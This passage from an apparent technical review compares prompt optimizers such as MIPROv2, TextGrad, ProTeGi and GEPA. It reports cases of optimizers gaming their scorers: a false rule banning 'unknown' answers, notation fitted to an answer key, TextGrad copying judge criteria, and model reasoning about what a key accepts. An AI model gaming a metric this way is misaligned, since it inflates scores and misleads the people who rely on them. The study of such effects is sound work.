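|---|---|---|---|
| Finding contradictions in prompts | Instruction | 46.2% | 64.0% |
| Choosing which agent speaks next | Instruction | 85.7% | 90.5% |
| Writing data-analysis code | Instruction | 87.5% | 90% |
| Detecting faulty code, detailed prompt | Demonstrations | 64.0% | 82.0% |
| Detecting faulty code, simple prompt | Instruction | 37.3% | 74.0% |

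The large gain on contradictions is only partly due to the optimizer. Lemos and colleagues first replaced their long prompt with a shorter handwritten one that named three types of contradiction, and this alone raised accuracy to 53.8%. MIPROv2 added the remaining 10 points. Adding demonstrations lowered the score to 61.5%, but the drop amounts to one judgement out of 39 (13 test prompts, each run three times). The best result, 76.9%, came from a modified MIPROv2 that they had given handwritten constraints.

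The other small gains are just as uncertain. The test for choosing the next agent had only 21 conversations, so the improvement is one more correct choice. The tuned instruction for writing code scored 90% as a plain system message but 83% in a copy of DSPy's full prompt format, which is lower than the score before tuning.

The choice of metric mattered when they tuned the detector of faulty code. Recall, the share of faulty programs that the detector catches, does not penalize false alarms, so a detector that called every program faulty would have perfect recall. The untuned prompt already had 100% recall but raised many false alarms. Tuning for recall therefore left most of them in place, and accuracy rose only to 70%. Tuning for exact agreement with the labels raised accuracy to the 82% in the table.

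In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) tested an adaptation of MIPRO on teams of agents, each with its own prompt. It tuned the agents one after another instead of searching over all their prompts together. The average gain was 0.1 points when the agents exchanged free-form messages, 4.8 when the messages had a few labelled parts, and 6.3 when they followed a strict format. The last two gains were larger than those of a GEPA-based optimizer. The stricter formats had lowered the untuned scores, so some of the gain only made up for that loss, but tuned teams with strict messages still did best overall (24.1%, compared with 21.3% for tuned teams with free-form messages). On HotpotQA the effect ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 20, and on a set of programming problems it was mostly close to zero.

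Sometimes the optimizer finds nothing better than the original prompt. In *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026), no MIPROv2 candidate beat the original prompt, probably because that prompt already contained the necessary constraints. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) tried MIPROv2 with six metrics, and for several of them the optimizer returned the original prompt. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), instructions tuned without demonstrations did clearly worse than handwritten ones on one task and negligibly better on another.

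A failed attempt wastes little money or time, since a typical run costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes, according to DSPy's guide to its optimizers. The guide recommends MIPROv2 for developers with 200 or more examples and plain bootstrapping for those with about ten.

### What the tuned pipeline has learned

DSPy saves a tuned program as a readable text file. *PA-CoT* (2026), which used bootstrapping as a baseline for a nutrition adviser, describes the result as a prompt with up to four automatically selected demonstrations. The metric was a verdict from GPT-4o mini, but the prompt contained only examples that had passed this judge, not its verdicts or criteria. When such a pipeline answers a new question, it imitates runs that scored well but cannot check how the new answer would score.

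This is close to Turner's account of reinforcement learning, in which reward strengthens whatever led to it without becoming the goal. On GSM8K, the filter strengthened the habit of calculating in the answer field, which improved the answers, and the model needed no information about the metric to pick up that habit. The same process could produce a fixed exploit such as guessing "yes", because runs that guess "yes" pass more often when most answers are "yes".

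As in OPRO, the instructions could carry information about the scorer to the task model. MIPRO's optimizer model receives training examples. In the 2024 version, it could also receive earlier instructions with their scores, but DSPy's documentation does not list these among MIPROv2's inputs.

The model's guesses about how answers are graded can also enter the prompt through the traces, because a demonstration includes the model's reasoning. Suppose that in one run the answer module considers which spelling an answer key would probably contain, picks that spelling and passes. The optimizer will copy this reasoning into the prompt as an example to follow, because the run scores the same as one that took the answer straight from the passages. The demonstrations that Khattab and colleagues print contain no such reasoning, but they come from a 2023 model. A developer who wants to rule it out has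 to read the reasoning in the saved demonstrations.

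## TextGrad: written criticism passed back through a pipeline

MIPRO identifies which module needs changing by comparing the scores of many trials. TextGrad, a Python library from Stanford University, starts from a few outputs. A language model writes down what is wrong with them, then works backwards to the prompts that led to them. In terms taken from neural network training, a piece of criticism is a "textual gradient", and passing it back from module to module is "backpropagation".

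### ProTeGi: criticism of a single prompt

The idea of treating criticism as a gradient comes from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which presented a tool called ProTeGi. ProTeGi tunes the prompt of one model call that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment is hate speech. In each step, it runs the prompt on 64 training examples and collects the mistakes in groups of four. For each group, the model gives four reasons why the prompt could have led to these mistakes. In a second call, the model edits the prompt to fix the problem. In numerical training, a gradient points in the direction that increases the error, and the update goes the opposite way. Similarly, each criticism describes what makes the prompt worse.

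The model also writes two paraphrases of every edited prompt, and ProTeGi keeps the best four candidates for the next step. Running every candidate on all the training data would cost too much, so it always tests the prompt p with the highest value of

Q(p) + c √(log t / N(p))

where Q(p) is the prompt's estimated score so far, N(p) is the number of examples it has run on, t counts the rounds of testing, and c sets how strongly to favor prompts with few tests. On the task of detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get an AI system to break its rules), this rule led to an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 when ProTeGi spread the same number of tests evenly. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were right.

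ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% over four classification tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo. It beat a search modelled on APE, which only paraphrased prompts, by 3.9%, so paraphrasing and selection achieved roughly three quarters of the gain without any criticism. The scores are probably a little high, because Pryzant and colleagues report the best test score among the final prompts. Test scores peaked after about three steps.

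Some of the criticism was useless. In one example, the model failed to flag a request for common child-grooming techniques "for my school project" as a jailbreak. The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, even though detecting them was the whole task. The edited prompt asked whether a message was about child grooming. In the hate-speech example, the edit did not address the criticism and instead defined hate speech from the model's general knowledge. ProTeGi depends on the scoring step to remove such edits.

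### From one prompt to a graph of calls

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the method to systems with any number of calls. A version appeared in *Nature* as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (2025). TextGrad treats a pipeline as a graph that links every text to the texts that went into it. With one model call and a model judge, a round of tuning looks like this:

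```
prediction = LLM(prompt + question)
evaluation = LLM(evaluation instruction + prediction)

criticism of prediction = LLM(prediction, evaluation)
criticism of prompt     = LLM(prompt, prediction, criticism of prediction)
new prompt              = LLM(prompt, criticism of prompt)
```

The evaluation takes the place of the loss, the number that training a neural network tries to reduce. It can be a judge's written opinion, a comparison with the answer key, or the output of a test suite or a chemistry simulator. In a longer pipeline, the criticism of any text v comes from the texts that the pipeline made directly from it:

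∂L/∂v = ⋃ ∇(v, w, ∂L/∂w), over all texts w made directly from v

Here L is the evaluation, ∂L/∂w is the criticism of w, and ∇ is a request to a language model to explain how v should change given that criticism. The sign ⋃ means that TextGrad collects the resulting comments in a list. Each link in the graph requires at most one extra model call.

The table traces one error back through the question-answering pipeline, alongside a calculation with a tiny network. The network multiplies its input by a weight w = 3, then multiplies the result by 2. Its input is 2 and the correct output is 10. The text in the table is invented.

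| Step | Network | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 × 2 = 12 | The second query asks for the parish's population, and the answer module gives that figure. |
| Loss | (12 − 10)² = 4 | "The question is about the archipelago, but the answer is the parish's population." |
| Gradient for the output | 2 × (12 − 10) = 4 | "The answer should be the population of Madeira." |
| Gradient for the middle step | 4 × 2 = 8 | "The second query should name Madeira, so that the search finds its article." |
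| Gradient for the weight or prompt | 8 × 2 = 16 | "The prompt should ask for names found in the first passages." |
| Update | w = 3 − 0.01 × 16 = 2.84 | The prompt gains the sentence "Use any place name you have already found." |
| Next run | Output 11.36, loss 1.85 | The second query is "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". |

The pipeline column omits a step in which a model must work out from the missing article what was wrong with the query. Nobody has to supply a correct query, so TextGrad addresses the credit assignment problem using only a verdict on the final answer.

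Of the two columns, only the numerical one comes with a guarantee. The number 16 measures how strongly the loss depends on the weight, and a small enough step in the opposite direction is certain to reduce the loss. Written criticism has no size, so TextGrad cannot measure which of two changes would help more. For example, the same error could also lead to the comment that the answer module should check which place a figure belongs to. When training examples pull a weight in opposite directions, their gradients partly cancel, but two contradictory comments both stay in the list. Such contradictions can easily arise when two searches share a prompt, as in Khattab and colleagues' pipeline. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call TextGrad's "gradient" a metaphor.

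### What TextGrad's prompts achieved

In TextGrad's 2024 prompt experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo did the tasks and GPT-4o wrote the criticism and the edits. Each run had 12 rounds of three training examples. TextGrad kept a new prompt only if it scored better in validation than the previous one, so the loop still proposed, ran, scored, and kept or discarded candidates. The figures are test accuracy in percent.

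| Task | Starting prompt ("Think step by step") | DSPy, 8 demonstrations | TextGrad, instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 77.8 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| Word sorting | 76.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| GSM8K | 72.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

DSPy used bootstrapping with random search here. Adding its demonstrations to TextGrad's instruction raised the GSM8K score only to 82.1%, so the two methods seem to have corrected many of the same mistakes. TextGrad's final GSM8K prompt asks the model to restate the problem, break it into steps and check the calculations, which is good advice for almost any word problem. (The library can also improve a single answer while the model is working on it, with no prompt tuning at all.)

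*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4-mini as the task model and GPT-5.4 as the optimizer. TextGrad raised accuracy from 18% to 44% on a harder object-counting task and from 24% to 34% on a task about geometric shapes. ProTeGi reached 20% and 32% on the same two tasks. On a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, the starting prompt already scored 98.0%, and no method gained more than 0.3 points.

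All these experiments tuned one prompt for one call, so they did not test whether criticism stays useful as it passes back through several modules. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026), co-written by TextGrad co-developer James Zou, tested this. On a four-module pipeline for HotpotQA, TextGrad lowered the F1 score from 33.9 to 24.9, while DSPy raised it to 44.9. On three other pipelines, TextGrad's effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.6.

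They then lengthened a code-writing pipeline from 4 to 20 modules. TextGrad's comments grew from about 2,000 tokens to more than 32,000, because each module's comments included those from later modules. Summarizing the comments kept them short but removed details such as line numbers, and the share of modules that improved after feedback fell from 36% to 5%. Gradients in neural networks can similarly explode or vanish over many layers. Chen and colleagues avoid the long chain by using a separate critic for each module. *TextResNet* (2026) instead sorts the comments by module and adds an instruction for the optimizer model to ignore those for other modules.

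### A test of the gradient analogy

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the criticism behaves like a gradient even for a single prompt. If it does, removing or corrupting the information a gradient needs should ruin the result.

The experiments all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with three sets of questions. GPQA Diamond contains expert-level multiple-choice science questions. In Web of Lies, characters make claims about who is lying, and the model has to decide whether each of three characters tells the truth, answering "unknown" if the clues are insufficient. In Multistep Arithmetic, the model has to work out a calculation using newly defined mathematical operators. Each set had 30 training questions, 50 validation questions and at least 120 test questions. A normal run went through the training questions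 once, in ten batches of three.

Melcer and colleagues ran each variant of the method with and without validation. In the unvalidated runs, every new prompt immediately replaced the old one, as in ordinary gradient descent. In the validated runs, the optimizer model wrote three new prompts per batch, and the best one replaced the old prompt only if it scored higher on the validation questions. They ran 30 trials of each unvalidated variant but only five of each validated one because of the cost.

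| Change to the method | Expected if criticism is a gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One request for a better prompt replaces the chain of criticisms | Worse prompts | Worse only on Web of Lies, in unvalidated runs |
| Wrong answer labels | Much worse prompts | No significant drop |
| No answer labels | Much worse prompts | Worse only on Web of Lies, in unvalidated runs |
| A request to improve the prompt, with no training data | No improvement | Better than the starting prompt on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic |
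| 100 steps instead of 10 | Training accuracy keeps rising as test accuracy levels off or falls | Training accuracy stays about the same |
| 100 steps with wrong labels | The model learns the wrong answers | It does not |

Each question kept the same wrong label throughout. For GPQA, the label was the option after the right one. Web of Lies questions got a random answer, and for the arithmetic the researchers added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the right result. They compared true and wrong labels in 12 pairs of variants and found no significant drop in any of them. In another 12 pairs, a critic model evaluated the answers without seeing the labels, which were used only to tune the critic's own prompt. Again, wrong labels caused no significant drop.

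Oddly, missing labels hurt performance on Web of Lies, although wrong labels did not. This may be because a wrong label still marks most answers as failures, which could be enough to produce advice to work more thoroughly. Without labels, the optimizer model has to detect the failures itself.

A prompt could also have raised the GPQA score easily by telling the model to solve each problem and then choose the next option, which would have matched the wrong key whenever the model's own answer was right. The long runs did not start matching the wrong key in 100 steps, which is evidence against the idea that the criticism moves a prompt toward whatever the metric rewards. But the optimizer model had only three questions at a time, and it would have needed the correct answers to hard science questions to notice the pattern.

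Training examples were still useful on Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic, where tuning with feedback did better than asking for an improved prompt without providing data, at least in the unvalidated runs. A model that reads its own failed attempts at a puzzle can give more specific advice than one that sees only the prompt, even if it has the wrong answer.

### A false rule that raised accuracy

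One validated run on Web of Lies produced an especially good prompt. To find out why it worked, Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt with each of its eight sections removed in turn, and also tested each section alone. The improvement came from the third section, which told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely, on the grounds that the puzzles always have definite answers.

This is false, since "unknown" is sometimes the right answer. But it is rarely right, and Claude usually gave it because it had stopped too early. Suppose that the answer to 10 of 100 puzzles is "unknown", and that the model answers "unknown" 40 times and is right 8 times. It also solves 55 of the other 60 puzzles, for a total of 63. If banning "unknown" leads it to solve 20 of the 32 puzzles it had given up on too early, it loses 8 points, gains 20 and scores 75.

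The rule began with a critic's mistake. In one batch, the task model had answered "unknown" to everything. The critic, which had no access to the labels, wrote that all three characters in one puzzle told the truth and that careful analysis would prove it, but the clues left one of them undecided. The criticism of the outputs generalized this into the claim that such puzzles have definite answers, and the criticism of the prompt included a recommendation to stress that point. The first version of the new section included advice against concluding "unknown" prematurely, and two rounds later the section had "NEVER" and "ALWAYS" in capitals.

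When the true labels went directly into the feedback, the criticism had to allow for puzzles whose correct answer was "unknown". The resulting prompts usually gave milder advice, such as trying several approaches first. That advice was more accurate, but Claude often followed it only in part and gave up early, so scores were lower.

Melcer and colleagues call the rule "prevalence hacking", because it gives up accuracy on the rare answer to do better on the common ones. It resembles the rule of answering "yes" whenever the passages don't settle a question, except that it may also improve the model's work on the task, by making it work longer and find real proofs. Where the clues leave the answer open, the rule forces a wrong answer, so it would lower the score on a set of puzzles with many such cases. The rule is therefore partly a gain in skill and partly a fixed exploit of how often each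 answer occurs. No part of the system had to reason about those frequencies, because a mistaken critic proposed the rule and it raised the validation score.

A follow-up experiment suggests that selection contributed a good deal in this setting. Validated runs on Web of Lies clearly beat unvalidated ones when each batch produced five new prompts, but validation made no significant difference when each batch produced only one. Rejecting bad edits therefore seems to have helped less than having more chances at a lucky edit, which fits Chen's finding that simply proposing prompts and selecting among them can match GEPA on average.

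### How much weight the null results can bear

"No significant drop" is weak evidence when a test would probably have missed a real one. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. For a drop of 0.8 standard deviations, usually considered large, the power was 0.79 in each unvalidated comparison but only 0.12 in each validated one. The unvalidated results are reasonable evidence against a large effect of wrong labels, but not against a small one. The validated results are almost no evidence against either, and those runs most resemble how people use TextGrad.

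Labels may also matter more for selection than for criticism. In an exploratory test where the training labels were already wrong, making the validation labels wrong as well lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic (p = 0.024, just under the threshold of 0.025). This makes sense, because validating against wrong labels favors prompts whose answers match those labels.

The study used one model and one implementation of the method, and it included no coding or tool-use tasks. Feedback in those tasks often contains specific facts, such as an error message, that general advice cannot replace. The study also tuned one prompt at a time, so it provides little evidence about longer pipelines.

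The finding that long runs do not overfit conflicts with other reports. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes TextGrad as highly prone to overfitting, with prompts that come to focus on individual cases. In an example from Xu and colleagues, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 88.9%, but by the twelfth step it had fallen to 73.2% and the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens. That run used criticism only of failures and had no validation. Its task model may also have been weaker, since Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo in most of their experiments. The results may be compatible, because a prompt can become too complicated for easy questions without memorizing the hard ones. Melcer and colleagues found that training accuracy didn't rise after the first pass, which is evidence against memorization but not against prompts becoming bloated.

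Xu and colleagues also found that the choice of examples matters a great deal. Starting from a prompt with 74.1% accuracy, an update based on a question the model had got wrong raised accuracy to 88.9%, while one based on a question it had got right lowered it to 38.5%. Wrong labels did not do similar damage in Melcer and colleagues' tests, even though they would make nearly every right answer look like a failure. This is perhaps because a stronger model writes sensible general advice whatever the example.

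### General advice or information about the metric

If wrong labels barely change the outcome, the criticism cannot convey much about which answers the scorer accepts. Melcer and colleagues think most of the gain comes from the general format of the task and from advice such as reasoning step by step or being brief enough to stay within the length limit. The tags around the final answer were the same in every run, so learning them cannot explain the gain. Claude's improvement on two of the three tasks without any data supports their view, as does the generic wording of TextGrad's GSM8K prompt.

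Advice of this kind should help less as models come to follow it unprompted. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) finds no significant gain in accuracy from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models, and argues that tuning can fix problems of "protocol" but cannot supply missing knowledge. But Xu and colleagues measured large gains with GPT-5.4-mini on object counting, which shows that some current models still benefit from being given a procedure. Xue and Yang's results in mathematics show that other optimizers learn more from feedback than Melcer and colleagues' loop did.

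A prompt that only contains advice to check each step gives the task model no information about the scorer, so it cannot make the pipeline optimize for the score. The rule about "unknown", however, does reflect a pattern in the answer key.

TextGrad's evaluation is a text, and when a model judge writes it, it may state what the judge rewards. The optimizer model can then copy those criteria into the prompt. *PrefPO* reports that TextGrad gamed its evaluation criteria in 86% of cases, compared with 37% for the paper's own method. An answer key reveals much less, since each label covers only one question.

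## GEPA: rewriting prompts after reading what went wrong

Agrawal and colleagues presented GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) at ICLR 2026. Like TextGrad, it has a language model read what a pipeline did and work out what to change. It also develops many versions of the pipeline side by side, as Promptbreeder does. GEPA makes fuller use of the scorer's output. For example, a test suite that compiles and runs a faulty program prints an error message before it returns a score of 0. Reinforcement learning uses only the 0, but a language model can also read the message.

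### One round of the search

GEPA starts with a pool that contains only the untuned pipeline, and runs it on every validation task. Here is how a later round might go for the question-answering pipeline:

1. GEPA picks a parent from the pool and runs it on three random training questions, recording each module's inputs, reasoning and outputs. Suppose the parent gets one question right.
2. A feedback function returns a score and a comment for each question. For HotpotQA, the comment lists the relevant articles that the searches have not yet found, such as the one on Madeira.
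3. GEPA picks one module to change, taking the modules in turn. This time it is the query module.
4. The optimizer model reads that module's prompt, the three records and the comments, and writes a new prompt.
5. The changed pipeline runs on the same three questions. If its score is no higher than the parent's, GEPA discards it.
6. If the score is higher, the new candidate joins the pool and runs on all 300 validation questions.

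When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The comments make credit assignment easier. TextGrad's critic has to infer from a wrong answer that the second search failed. GEPA's optimizer model gets this information directly, because HotpotQA lists the articles each question requires.

GEPA gives the optimizer model a fixed, human-written request to infer a detailed description of the task, record specialized facts that may not be available later, and include any strategy that would work generally. Unlike OPRO's meta-prompt, the request contains no instruction to aim for a high score.

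A rejected rewrite uses 6 rollouts and an accepted one uses 306, so most of the budget goes to validation. The test on three questions uses few rollouts but is unreliable. If the parent and the rewrite each had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, the rewrite would still score higher about a third of the time. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) uses only such small tests until it has 100 prompts, and then validates 20 of them fully. One or the other of its two versions had the best score in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, although GEPA used 30 full validations. Having two versions gave it two chances at the best score, but the result still suggests that GEPA validates more than it needs to.

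### Choosing a parent: three candidates and four tasks

The obvious parent is the candidate with the highest average score, but a search that always picks it can spend the whole budget on rewrites that don't improve it. GEPA also gives a chance to candidates that do best on particular tasks. Suppose three candidates have these validation results, with 1 for a correct answer:

| Question | A | B | C | Best candidates |
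|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Average | 75% | 50% | 25% | |

A dominates B, which means that A does at least as well on every question and better on at least one, so GEPA leaves B out. A and C form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. A is among the best on three questions and C on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4.

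B's average score is twice C's, but A also solves every question that B solves. C may contain the one rule that solves question 4, and a rewrite of C could add what it lacks.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. Pareto selection improved on the untuned pipelines by an average of 12.4 points. Always rewriting the best candidate improved on them by 6.1 points, and beam search, which keeps the best four candidates, by 5.1.

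### Merging two lineages

GEPA can also merge two candidates that descend from the same ancestor. Suppose one candidate has an improved prompt for the query module and the other has an improved prompt for the answer module. The merged candidate takes both new prompts. If both candidates have changed the same module, the merge uses the version from the higher-scoring one. The ancestor must not score higher than either candidate, and a run makes at most five merges. Merging is optional, and the main results below are for GEPA without it.

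### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The main experiments cover six benchmarks. HotpotQA requires searching Wikipedia for answers to questions, and HoVer requires searching it for evidence about claims. The pipeline for each has four modules. IFBench tests whether a system follows exact instructions, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, a trusted model rewrites a private request so that an outside model can help without learning personal details. AIME-2025 (30 competition problems, each run five times) and LiveBench-Math test mathematics, and the pipeline for each has a single module.

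The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. In each of 500 steps, the model tried four tasks 12 times each, or 24,000 rollouts per benchmark in total. In GEPA's runs, Qwen3 8B both did the tasks and wrote the new prompts. The figures are test scores.

| Qwen3 8B | Untuned | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
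| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA raised the average score from 45.23 to 54.85, compared with 48.91 for GRPO and 47.84 for MIPROv2. It beat GRPO on five benchmarks, though only by 0.7 points on LiveBench-Math. GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME, a difference of 9 answers out of 150.

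The setup of the comparison favors GEPA in two ways. GEPA's biggest leads over GRPO were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the comments GEPA received named the missing articles. GRPO received only the scores, so part of the lead may come from better information rather than a better way of learning. GRPO may also have stopped too early. It gained only one point on HotpotQA, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other recent work trains on up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They tried several training settings for GRPO by hand. On a shorter version of HoVer, the gap was similar when GRPO trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones. The results are good evidence that GEPA learns more from a few thousand rollouts, but they don't show which method would win with many more.

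### GPT-4.1 Mini, and prompts that move between models

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other prompt optimizers on GPT-4.1 Mini, using roughly equal budgets. They also tested GPT-4.1 Mini with the exact prompts that GEPA had written with and for Qwen3 8B.

| GPT-4.1 Mini | Untuned | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA | GEPA's prompts for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
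| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 | 59.3 |

GEPA gained 12.19 points on average, compared with 5.64 for MIPROv2 and 6.11 for TextGrad. TextGrad had access to the same comments as GEPA, except those addressed to individual modules.

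GEPA's prompts contain only instructions, and they were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which also contain demonstrations. In 2024 tests by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, demonstrations had usually helped more than instructions. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change to GEPA's design and to newer models that follow instructions better.

The prompts written for Qwen gained 9.00 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, more than either competing optimizer gained by tuning for that model directly. Phrases that relied on quirks of Qwen would not have transferred this well, so GEPA must have learned mostly about the tasks. The gains carried over best where the pipeline has a particular structure to learn. On HotpotQA, Qwen's prompts gained 27.7 points, compared with 31.0 from direct tuning, and on HoVer they did better than direct tuning. On the two mathematics benchmarks, they gained only 4.5 points,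 compared with 15.9 from direct tuning.

However, transfer between models does not show whether a prompt contains knowledge of the task or of the scorer. Both models were scored against the same answer keys, so a rule about the accepted form of an answer would help both.

### What the prompts contain

The starting prompt for PUPA only asks for a request that lets an outside model help without learning private information. It scored 82.3. The next version on the path to the winner scored 91.0, and two later ones scored 94.4 and 94.7. The final prompt is several pages long. It lists what to remove (names, places, exact dates, internal product names) and what to use instead, such as "over the past year" for a date. It also warns against hiding only part of a name. Its guidance is all about the task and doesn't mention a score, a metric or a judge.

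One of these lessons seems to be bad advice. For when a user wants a biography of a named person, the prompt includes advice to ask the outside model for four paragraphs about "a notable individual". This protects the name, but the outside model can't write the biography without knowing who the person is. PUPA's metric combines the quality of the response with the amount of private information leaked, so the rule could raise the score on balance while making the response useless.

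The prompt for HotpotQA's answer module presents the style of the answer key as general rules for good answers. It tells the model to give a nickname alone, to answer yes-or-no questions in one word, and to write "car-sharing company" without a nationality. Rules like these probably account for a good part of the rise from 38.0% to 69.0%. MIPROv2 gained nothing on HotpotQA when it tuned only instructions, but gained 20 points when it added demonstrations, which show the accepted form.

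Some rules also fit only a few of the training tasks. One prompt for Qwen includes notes on football players' birth dates and on which airports have control towers, perhaps because the optimizer model is asked for specialized facts. In IFBench, some training queries ask the model to repeat the query before answering. GEPA wrote a prompt that tells Qwen to do this every time, whether or not the query calls for it, while the prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini's first module asks for repetition only when the query does.

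Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, rewarding prompts that described the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail. The winning prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins into the instructions. On AIME-2025, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the answer placeholder instead of an actual answer. The prompt contains no instruction to fail. As in a steering loop, the goal of lowering the score was built only into the search, and GPT-5 Mini didn't need to be given it.

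### Tests on local reasoning models

In October 2026, Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA on two newer models that reason before answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, which they ran on Apple computers. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the new prompts. They compared a one-line starting prompt, GEPA's prompt and a carefully handwritten one on 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 MATH-500 problems. They scored HotpotQA by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and MATH-500 by exact match.

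| Task and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | Handwritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 90.8 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.8 |

On HotpotQA with Qwen, GEPA found nothing better than the one-line prompt and returned it unchanged. This does not contradict the large gains in the original study. Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs with each question and used a single model call, so there were no searches to improve, and the models already gave short answers.

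To find out where the gain on MATH-500 came from, they checked every problem on which DeepSeek's result had changed. With GEPA's prompt, 18 problems went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had used up its 4,096-token limit without giving an answer. In the other 6, the earlier answer was mathematically correct but in a form the scorer rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case in which GEPA's prompt had corrected faulty reasoning.

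Finishing within the limit would be a real improvement for a user, but writing the degree sign only improves the score. GEPA's prompt addresses both, with notation rules that match the answer key and an instruction to output only the final answer.

The Qwen gain is harder to explain. Qwen solved 22 problems only with GEPA's prompt and 3 only with the one-line prompt. Each prompt had one timeout, so the difference does not come from failed calls. Giummarra and colleagues do not claim that the model's reasoning itself improved. GEPA's prompt shortened responses, but it was so long that the total number of tokens per problem rose by 63%.

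### Merging, and how much results vary between runs

In the original experiments, merging raised GEPA's average score by 1.14 points with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it by 2.45 with Qwen3 8B, where the IFBench score dropped from 38.6 to 28.2. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined this difference by testing nine configurations on five datasets with both models. The configurations combined three options for when merging could begin (at once, after progress stalled, or after a third of the budget) with three options for handling a prompt that both parents had changed (keep the better one, join them, or have a model summarize them).

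For each of the ten pairs of model and dataset, at least one of the nine merging configurations beat GEPA without merging. They conclude that merging can help if it is set up well, but this result is weak evidence, because they picked each winner by its test score. If merging made no difference, the ten scores for each pair would differ only by chance, and a merging configuration would still come first in about nine pairs out of ten. The best configuration also changed when they repeated runs with different random seeds.

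Three of the 90 results were at least 20 points below GEPA without merging, and the worst was 35.7 points below. The failures that were rerun did not recur.

Rewriting accounted for most of the progress. With Qwen, an accepted rewrite raised the validation score by an average of 2.3 points across the five datasets, while a merge raised it by 0.1. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a rewrite raised the score by 1.8 points and a merge lowered it by 0.5. A merge can still be useful if later rewrites build on it, but this study does not measure that.

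The repeated runs without merging may be the most important part of the study, because they test GEPA itself. Here they are next to the original results for GPT-4.1 Mini:

| | Original, untuned | Original, GEPA | Reruns of GEPA, average of three | Standard deviation of the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 69.0 | 58.2 | 4.0 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.6 | 0.8 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 51.7 | 46.2 | 2.1 |

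Zhao and colleagues used the same starting prompts and budgets, but their scores were lower on all three benchmarks, and on HoVer they only matched the original untuned pipeline. Differences in the search set-up could have lowered the untuned scores too, so the lower scores don't clearly show a failure to replicate. But with a standard deviation of 4 points, small differences between single runs are weak evidence that one method is better. GEPA's leads over GRPO on HotpotQA and HoVer are far too big to be noise of this kind, but its leads on IFBench and LiveBench-Math could be.

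The study also found that choosing by validation score did not help on IFBench. Across the ten configurations, including the one without merging, the correlation between validation and test scores was about zero for both models. IFBench's test set uses kinds of constraints that are absent from the training and validation data, so a rule that fits the old constraints may not help with the new ones. On HotpotQA, the correlations were 0.89 for Qwen and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

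### Teams of agents

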